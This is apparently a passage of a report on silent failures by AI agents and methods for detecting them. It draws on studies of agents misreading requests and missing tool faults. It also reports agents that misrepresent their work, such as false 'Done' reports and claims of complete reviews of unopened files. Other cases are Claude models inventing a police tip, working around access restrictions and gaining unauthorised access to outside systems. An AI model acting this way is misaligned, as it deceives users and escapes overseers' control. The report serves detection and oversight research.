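All the rates of misalignment and pushback in the coding logs count only cases in which a developer objected. In the chat logs, users left about half the failures in longer conversations unflagged, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for these coding sessions. Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which a developer silently rejects the agent's work or edits the code. Colban's second login system also would not have counted until she complained about its effects.

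The missing cases also distort the ranking of the seven forms. A developer can fix a small bug in the editor faster than they can describe it, much as doctors correct a scribe's draft themselves. But someone whose instructions an agent keeps ignoring has good reason to complain. Faulty code may therefore be more common, relative to broken instructions, than the table suggests. Work on the visible parts of a program had one of the highest pushback rates in SWE-chat, at 74%. This may be because developers can see those faults on the screen, but they may also be more particular about how a page looks.

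Whole sessions can also be missing from SWE-chat. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, there may be no commit and so no record. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

The committed code contains some evidence of what developers missed or accepted. Baumann and colleagues used a program to check the code for security weaknesses before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people alone. A third of all the weaknesses were violations of a single rule about how projects refer to outside software, so many may be minor. But each was still in the code when the developer committed it, whether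 or not anyone had complained about it during the session.

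## Silent failures when an agent works through many steps alone

In a conversation, each reply gives the other person a chance to see how they were understood. An agent may take fifty steps between two messages from its user, and if it misreads the request at the start, all fifty can build on that misreading before the user has a chance to notice it.

### One misread date

Suppose Priya runs evening classes and has an agent that can use her calendar, booking system, website and email. On Monday 2 March she writes, "Cancel next Friday's pottery class, find a new date and tell everyone." She means 13 March, because she would call the 6th "this Friday", but the agent takes her to mean the 6th.

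| Step | What the agent does | Result it gets back | What it would take to put things right at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the class | A pottery class on 6 March | "No, the 13th" |
| 2 | Cancels the studio for the 6th | Booking cancelled | Booking the studio again, if it is still free |
| 3 | Books the studio for Tuesday 17 March | Booking confirmed | The same, since the new date can stay |
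| 4 | Changes the class page on the website | Page saved | Correcting the page as well |
| 5 | Emails the 18 students | 18 messages sent | Writing to all 18 again, though some may have made other plans |

After looking at the calendar, a human assistant might well have asked "the sixth?", and Priya could have corrected the date in three words. The agent looked at the same calendar, but she didn't see what it found. In its first message to her, sent after the work is done, the agent reports that next Friday's class is cancelled, the new date is 17 March, and all 18 students know. Because the report uses her phrase "next Friday", it would read the same if the agent had chosen the 13th. She discovers the mistake on the 6th, when she turns up to teach and nobody comes.

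Every tool in this example worked, and the only error was a misreading of two words. A misreading needs to happen only once, at the start, but with technical faults, each step gives a tool another chance to fail. If every step had an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed fault, a fifty-step task would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Late correction also differs from repair in conversation because the agent has already acted on the misunderstanding. "No, the 13th" is enough if the assistant has only misunderstood the date, but after step 5 the room is still cancelled and 18 people still have the wrong information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found the same difficulty in their collection of 695 publicly reported incidents. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen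 for about $31. Another agent, while testing what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the incidents by autonomy. In 453 of them, a person was involved in every action the system took, and in 242 the agent took the lead. In 54 of the 242 agent-led incidents (22%), someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, compared with 6 of the other 453 (1%). Errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people were less common in the agent-led incidents (16%) than in the others (25%). Public databases contain only failures that somebody eventually found and reported, and the researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The figures therefore can't show whether autonomy hides failures, though they fit the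 idea that people often find out too late to step in.

### What tools and tests can correct

An agent working alone still gets feedback from the software it uses. Commands return error messages, databases reject bad entries, and tests pass or fail. In the coding logs, agents corrected themselves most often after running a faulty command, which returns an error immediately.

This feedback is much better at exposing technical faults than misread requests, because it exposes a misreading only when the facts happen to conflict with it. The booking system can show whether the agent cancelled the studio for 6 March, but not whether Priya wanted that. The message "Booking cancelled" makes the agent's misreading look correct, a garden path like the one at Suchman's photocopier. If there had been no class on the 6th, the calendar would have come back empty and the agent might have reconsidered.

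Tests have a similar limit. If Priya had written a check that the class on the 6th must stay in the calendar, it would have failed at step 2, but an agent writing the check would probably test that the 6th is free, and that check would pass. The analogy with conversation therefore holds well for misunderstandings. For technical faults, it holds only to the extent that agents miss what their tools return.

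### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents fail silently by breaking their tools on purpose. The agents worked through 24 simulated tasks involving things like files, share trading, travel bookings and a car's controls. Each trial had at most one fault, usually early, and the tools behaved normally afterwards. Three kinds of fault gave the agent an explicit error: the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected a setting as if it had been renamed. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

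Six models ran 1,920 trials. In some, the agent didn't call the affected tool, so the fault never occurred. That left 1,694 trials to analyse. A language model read what the agent wrote after the call and judged, without being told whether there was a fault, whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What happened | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a separate fault-free run | Extra steps |
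|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Tool timed out | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Tool missing | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Setting renamed | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the three kinds of explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall. They responded to all three kinds in almost the same way, although the errors call for different remedies. The figure for wrong values is less certain (95% confidence interval: 46% to 71%), partly because there were only 24 tasks.

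Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the 306 fault-free trials, in which the call had succeeded, so some of the reports counted in the 58.8% probably had nothing to do with the wrong value. If agents would have raised a false alarm in 26.8% of trials anyway, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same adjustment lowers the figure for explicit errors only slightly, to 88%.

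Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content a tool returns. An agent can read an error without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare that value with something else, such as a car's fuel level with the capacity of its tank. In some trials the agents explained the inconsistency away in their report to the user.

Asking the models to check their results did not help them catch errors. In a separate set of 480 trials, Kraishan told two versions of Claude to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They treated wrong values as a problem in 59.6% of trials with this instruction and 60.6% without it. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning improved detection, but their models were judging a single result on request, while Kraishan's were in the middle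 of a longer task.

Models that reason at length before answering did no better either. Kraishan compared three of them with ordinary models from the same families, on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Perhaps the reasoning models sometimes noticed a fault and worked around it without mentioning it. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so it would have counted these cases as misses.

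The recovery figures need some care because agents don't do the same thing every time. When a model did a task twice without any fault, the results matched in only 63.3% of cases. Recovery fell clearly below that level only when a tool had disappeared. The result for wrong values doesn't show that users were told the truth, because Kraishan corrupted only what the agent read. The underlying files or bookings were correct, so an agent could leave everything in order and still tell its user the wrong balance. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing the fault went with somewhat better recovery. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the link was too weak to rule out chance.

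These results come from only three pairs of models, so they can't show what reasoning models do in general. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. By October 2026, all were well behind the strongest models, which may catch more wrong values, and the reasoning versions were allowed only a little deliberation. The drop in noticing wrong values was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. For Claude it depended on the method of analysis, and for DeepSeek it could have been chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

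The trials were also short, with a limit of 15 tool calls, which 27% of them reached. They tested only technical faults, not misread requests, which are probably harder for an agent to notice than Kraishan's wrong values. A wrong fuel level conflicts with the size of the tank, but Priya's tools returned nothing wrong.

### Eight weeks with one assistant

In the experiment, a fault lasted for one call. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows how long faults can last in a system that runs day and night. Wu operates a personal assistant built on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and running on a single Mac. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and writing digests, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Most of this work starts on a schedule, so there is often no recent request to compare the result with.

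Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked healthy. When the study ended, the system had 4,286 tests and 827 other checks. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone left out a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the problem | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |
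| The system lost the error or its cause | 5 | An alert reported only "502: Bad Gateway" when a service had used up its free quota |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of them right, and ran without its filter for five days |
| A false but plausible text replaced the error | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
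| The computer or app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded up long messages at an undocumented length |

Almost all of these are technical faults in which something broke and no usable warning reached the owner. The assistant did not misunderstand what he wanted from a backup or a digest.

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software reserved that name for a control file, and text in it caused the model to answer with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another part of the system removed the code before sending each reply, so the owner wrote messages and got nothing back. He could at least tell that something was wrong, because he was expecting a reply.

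He had no such cue in the 60-day failure. Backups to an external disk were failing because macOS denied the scheduled job access to it. Over several weeks, Wu tested and ruled out six explanations. The same restriction was blocking the tools he used to investigate, and the system recorded their empty results as normal. An empty result looked the same whether there was nothing to find or the tool had been denied access. Similarly, Laura could not tell from "still looks clean" whether ChatGPT could see the stain.

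### Errors that became news

In the most distinctive incidents, the model turned an error into normal-looking output. In one case, an assistant read about 290 notes every night and looked for themes that connected them. One night, a malformed character cut off a request to the model, and the request failed. A logging function then printed the error where the next stage expected themes. The model at that stage received a list of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models). The owner received the analysis as an ordinary digest.

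Kraishan's agents nearly always reacted to explicit errors. This error was also explicit, but the model received it as material to summarise rather than as the result of a failed call. How well an agent handles an error can therefore depend on where the error appears in its input. Wu fixed the main cause with one change that sent the log messages elsewhere.

In another case, a technical fault caused a misunderstanding. The system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question about the system's design thirty-six minutes later, the model replied that it had received the follow-up task from the alert and told him to change a security setting on his Mac. He could see at once that this did not answer his question. The invented crisis was harder to catch because he had not asked anything that night.

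### Who noticed

According to Wu, people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, often through remarks as simple as "this digest looks shallow" or "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". Unit tests caught almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents: a fault caught by a test would not have counted as silent.

Some tests relied on the same wrong assumptions as the code they tested. In one incident, 12 tests passed because they used a style of heading that the real program never produced, and the owner got three messages instead of four. In another, 67 checks could not fail because they had been running empty instructions for months. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. In 12 of them, nobody had thought to check the thing that went wrong.

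The study covers one system with one owner, who reads its output unusually closely. He classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped to build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. No independent person checked the classification. Another household might find fewer failures by reading the output, or take longer to find them. The study also includes only failures that someone had found by the time it ended, so it may be missing those that stay hidden longest.

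### Months before anyone looked

Large companies also discover some agent failures late, even when they keep a full record. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip through the form.

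Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

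The instructions left a gap and no tool failed, so this case is closer to a misunderstood request than to a technical fault. But the gap doesn't fully explain what happened, because permission to fill in a form didn't extend to inventing a sighting. Nobody was reading along as the agent worked, whereas a person giving the instructions one page at a time would probably have objected when the police site came up.

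The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label had kept the tip from investigators without leading anyone to the agent that wrote it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

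In most of the other actions in the report, Claude met a restriction, such as a fee for access to data, and worked around it instead of stopping. These actions were neither misunderstandings nor technical faults. In Kraishan's experiment, changing course after a failed call counted as a sign that an agent could adapt, but here it was the failure, even though the task could look like a success to the agent.

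*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests and only later at runs with ordinary internet access. It considers the real-world impact minimal and had not finished the review when it published. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't calculate how often such actions occur or how long they typically go undiscovered.

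Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case that took longer to find. In four tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The error made the instructions false, so an agent could understand them perfectly and still attack a real target.

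Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. The company found them about seven months later, in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

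## Ways to detect silent failures, and how well they work

Priya could have stopped the wrong cancellation if her agent had written "Friday 6 March" before it acted. Other checks could have caught the mistake later, or at least shown how often such mistakes happen. Each of the six methods in the table compares the agent's work with something different, and the mistakes a method misses depend largely on what it uses for comparison.

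| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the request | The request and what the agent has found so far | A plan for the user to accept or correct | Misreadings that the wording hides, and mistakes made afterwards |
| Stopping to ask | A gap the agent has noticed, or an action that is costly to undo | A question | Gaps the agent hasn't noticed |
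| Watching indirect signs | Rewording, manual edits, reverted work, abandoned sessions | A list of tasks that may have gone wrong | Failures the user hasn't noticed |
| Checking independently | The agent's report, its record of actions and the finished work | Claims or results that don't hold up | Misread requests, unless the checker knows what the user wanted |
| Audits and planted errors | A random sample of tasks, or tasks with a known error | An estimate of how much the other methods miss | Rare failures, and errors unlike the planted ones |
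| Simulated users | Recordings of real sessions | Trial conversations with a new agent before release | Problems that the recorded users let pass |

### Restating the request in new words

A useful restatement for Priya would be "I'll cancel the class on Friday 6 March, find a new date and email the 18 students." The agent has to look at the calendar to write this, but it doesn't have to change anything. "I'll cancel next Friday's class" would hide the misreading, just as the agent's final report did.

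*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) includes stating assumptions in what it calls task alignment, which concerns how far the agent's version of a task is from the one the user has in mind. The agent has only its own version, so it can't measure the difference alone. If the agent states its version, the user can compare the two.

The closest test of this method comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built *SWE-Clar* from 100 software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client, who confirmed or corrected its interpretations. The researchers then continued from that conversation in two separate runs. The agent built the software in one run, and in the other it answered questions about what the client wanted, 512 across all the jobs.

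Depending on the model, the software met 34–68% of the requirements that the agent had explained wrongly, compared with 86–91% of those it had explained correctly. Having the agent explain the requirements can therefore expose misunderstandings. But for 6.1–7.8% of all requirements, the agent's explanation was correct and the software still failed the test. A client who had approved those explanations would have had no reason to expect a problem, so someone still has to check the software.

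A restatement can also introduce an error while sounding like agreement. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a frustrating coding session in which Bensen told a model that they would return to a shared framework later, but that today he needed a way out. The model answered "Got it", praised the decision and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen interprets this as the model treating a commitment he had postponed as one he had rejected. He showed the exchange to models from 10 families, and none identified the reversal without help.

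This is weak evidence about models in general because it comes from one exchange in Bensen's own work, and he judged all the answers himself and changed his prompts along the way. The model may also have meant only that today's plan would not include unifying the code. Even so, someone who reads "Got it" and skims the rest could miss a real reversal. A short list of dates, files or recipients is easier to check than a friendly summary.

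### Stopping to ask

Priya's agent could also have asked before it cancelled the studio or emailed the students. Actions that can't be undone seem to be rare, so an agent could ask before each one without interrupting people much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action from the action itself and its context, without seeing the whole task. Some actions are also hard to classify. For example, Priya can reverse a studio cancellation only until somebody else books the room.

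Anthropic also found that in 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite among the open-source developers in SWE-chat, who interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them questions. It also asked questions at a much lower rate than in Anthropic's study, which surprised them. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their sessions and may use the agent differently. The two studies may also count different kinds of stops. In Anthropic's classification, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

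Neither study can show whether the agent asked when it needed to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of 300 programming and database tasks. They took tasks that models could usually solve and put three to five gaps in each. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" left out how short a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated person who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

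| Model | Database tasks, with all details given | Database tasks, when it had to ask | Programming tasks, with all details given | Programming tasks, when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing, while Claude did so more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

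In the database tasks, Claude's questions uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent may therefore need to explore first and ask before it changes anything, rather than ask everything at the start. Priya's message gave little sign of a problem, but a calendar with pottery classes on both Fridays would have been a good reason to ask.

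Agents can also ask too much, so Trinh and colleagues score questions on two measures. Precision (P) is the share of questions that were relevant to a gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps that the questions resolved:

score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. This scoring discourages agents from asking about everything, but it weights every gap equally. In real work, a question that prevents 18 wrong emails matters more than one about the colour of a button.

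Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and earned a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of the type it hadn't trained on. The simulated person answered "irrelevant question" unless a question matched a listed gap, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond. All four models in the table also have stronger successors.

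Newer models do much better when they can ask questions and are told to. SWE-Clar required agents to clarify important details before they started building. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The results don't show whether the agents would have asked without being told to. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when an agent working alone would already have started.

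### Watching for indirect signs

Some users correct an agent's work without telling it, so the chat log contains no complaint. Software that also has access to the files could detect when a developer rewrites a function or restores an old version. SWE-chat provides some of this evidence because it records which code developers kept.

A similar system could have monitored Priya's bookings. After the empty class on the 6th, she would probably cancel the class on the 13th by hand. If the system linked that cancellation to her request from 2 March, it could flag the earlier task even if she never complained. The flag would come too late to prevent the harm, but it could help the developer find similar mistakes.

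These signs rarely show why the user acted. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. Users also interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), they had enough help to continue alone (7%), they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or they had changed the requirements (5%). An alarm after every interruption would often flag work that was going well. Deleted code is also ambiguous, since people delete experiments they no longer need.

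The method's main strength is that it can find failures that users noticed but didn't report. It misses failures that nobody noticed, because they give the user no reason to act differently.

### Checking without relying on the agent's report

In one coding session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the code to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The proposed change that the user wanted to update still had conflicts. Because the tests and the code were real, only checking the intended repository could show that the job was unfinished.

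Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what its work achieved. They then used this classification to build FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did before writing it.

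FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and 91% of its alarms were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. A checker may therefore need instructions on which comparisons to make. This could also help explain why a general instruction to check each result didn't help the agents in Kraishan's experiment, though those were weaker models doing a different job.

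FaithDetector correctly flagged, for example, an agent's claim to have built "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. But it also rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted that claim because the file had been missing before and the installation had succeeded. They left out claims they couldn't verify or refute from the records, which probably made the test easier than real use.

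FaithDetector would not have helped Priya. Her agent reported that it had cancelled next Friday's class, and its records supported this, given how it had read the date. To find the mistake, a checker would need separate evidence of what she wanted, such as a note in her diary that she would be away on the 13th. Another model with only her message could misread it the same way.

Checking is easier when somebody has defined success in advance. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and then reported whether they had completed the task. A separate program checked the outcome, and the agents did not see its result. Three agents made 75 attempts each. They correctly reported 88–98% of their successes, but also claimed success in 15–34% of their failed attempts. The shares for failed attempts are imprecise because each agent failed only 20 to 41 times.

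### Random audits and planted errors

A detector's alarms, like complaints in chat logs, don't show how many failures were missed, so someone also has to check a random sample of all tasks.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, took one agent's report from each where they could, and judged 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Tang and colleagues counted only claims that a developer had disputed, and found false reports in at most 18% of sessions. The two studies used different collections, and Yang and colleagues also counted small mistakes, such as reporting 14 to-do items instead of 10. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if users let many false claims pass.

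Audits are slow when failures are rare, and reviewers may miss the same things as the agent. Planted errors avoid the second problem because the researcher already knows what is wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) hid one to four defects in each of several sets of files, including a billing service and a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked 12 models to review them. They also checked each agent's records to see which files it had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

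Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unopened files. The table shows how often they missed the planted defects.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
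| Left files unopened and said so | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most defects, but their users, unlike those who received a false claim of completeness, knew that more checking was needed. When an agent had read all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, compared with 2% when it hadn't. Most of the misses in incomplete reviews therefore probably occurred because the agent hadn't read the necessary lines, which a check of its records can detect.

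Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reviewing difficult, and adjusted them while testing a Claude model, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Planted errors can test the checks as well as the agents. For each SWE-Clar job, Li and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately broke one requirement, and their tests rejected all 100 programs. The tests also accepted correct programs that were written differently. This is good evidence that the tests work, but the broken programs covered only 100 of the 512 requirements. Anyone who plants errors in a working service also needs to keep them away from real customers, for example by using a copy of the system.

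### Simulated users

Developers can try to find failures before they affect users by replaying recorded sessions with a new agent, but the recorded user's messages may not fit what the new agent does. For example, a complaint that the agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent hasn't saved anything.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) addresses this problem by using language models to turn a recording into a list of what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what led them to raise each request. After each turn by the new agent, a model compares the agent's work with the list, updates which requests are still open, and writes the next user message in a style similar to the original user's.

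To test the simulated users, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two agents. They told one to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. If a simulated user is realistic, the second agent should score better by meeting more of the goals or needing fewer messages. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won 51–56%, which could have been chance.

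The simulated users still behaved differently from the real users. In 52% of the replays, the simulated user asked for work the real user had never requested, and in 21% it left out a request that still applied. When 16 developers reviewed replays of their own sessions, they said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't.

SWE-WhatIf's most serious weakness for detecting silent failures is that it treats every outcome the user didn't object to as accepted. If a developer overlooked a false report in the original session, the simulated developer may accept the same false report from a new agent. But the simulated developer also reads every action and its result, which a real developer may only skim, so it could object to problems the real developer would have missed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

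Other research suggests caution about testing with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A test with cooperative simulated users could therefore miss failures that occur when a real user explains little or gives up.

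### How many alarms would be right

A detector can catch most silent failures and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and 50 of them fail silently. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated 58.8% of planted wrong values as a problem and also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. A detector with those rates would flag about 29 of the 50 failures and about 255 of the 950 successful tasks, so about 90% of its alarms would be false.

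| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Sound tasks | 255 | 695 | 950 |
| All tasks | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Only 29 of the 284 alarms, about one in ten, would be right. Kraishan's rates come from agents reacting to single results from simulated tools, not from a detector judging whole tasks. Those tools also produced some errors of their own, so some reports in fault-free trials may have been correct. The numbers for a working service could be very different.

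When most tasks are sound, as in this example, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few failures. If the detector caught all 50 failures but raised as many false alarms as before, 16% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught only 58.8% of failures but raised false alarms on 5% of sound tasks, 38% would be right.

FaithDetector has a much lower false-alarm rate, about 2.2% of sound claims. But the reports in that study had about six claims each, and a single false alarm sends a report for checking. If the mistakes were independent, FaithDetector would flag about 12% of completely sound reports. In the example, that would mean roughly 115 false alarms and 43 or 44 true ones, so just over a quarter of the alarms would be right. Its accuracy in the study was much higher, at 91%, partly because about a fifth of the claims there were unfaithful.

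Auditing the 716 tasks without an alarm would also find failures slowly. Only 21 of those tasks failed, so a random sample of 100 would include about three failures.

### The cost of constant checking

If a person needed five minutes for each of the 284 alarms, checking them all would take almost 24 hours, 21 of them spent on sound tasks. Finding each real failure would take about 50 minutes. Yang and colleagues found that once a user had challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, though half the cases took under 6 minutes. Their figures leave out the user's own time and all the false claims that nobody caught. But they suggest that for many small coding errors, checking every alarm could take longer than fixing the problem later. Spending 50 minutes may still be worthwhile when the failure involves a payment, a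 deleted database or an email to 18 people.

People check less as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users interrupt only for problems they notice. When Anthropic's business customers used agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, where an early misreading can affect more later steps.

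Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, which Anthropic says makes the work harder for users to follow. When Smyth and colleagues required such delegation, the agents opened more files. But they still didn't disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

Having agents ask more questions isn't a free alternative, since people who had answered an assistant's questions read its recommendations less carefully.

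### The privacy cost of recording

Most of these methods need a record of what the agent did, and some also need one of what the user did afterwards. Priya's record would include her calendar, her emails and the names of 18 students who never agreed to take part. A coding log can contain passwords and a company's private code.

Researchers can remove some of this material. Baumann and colleagues used only sessions that developers had chosen to publish, collected no images, and ran software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and access keys before releasing the data. But developers who publish their sessions may differ from those who don't, and the sessions in SWE-chat come mostly from early adopters working on open-source projects. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about failures in hospitals or banks, where mistakes may matter more and records are harder to share.

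Stronger privacy can also make the results harder to verify. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customer data behind their study, so they relied on Claude's labels and checked them against internal data where possible. If Claude mistook a routine pause for a request for clarification, an outsider couldn't find the mistake.

Simulated users add a further risk, because a model of how someone writes and makes decisions could be used to imitate them. Kim and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. In their study with 16 developers, they replaced passwords and identifying details before any data left the participants' computers, uploaded only the parts of each session they needed, and deleted the sessions and the models built from them after generating the replays.

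Some checks can store less data. A program that compares Priya's bookings with a date she has confirmed needs only the date and the bookings, so it could run on her own computer without storing the conversation. But if the program missed a failure, the developer would have no record from which to work out why.
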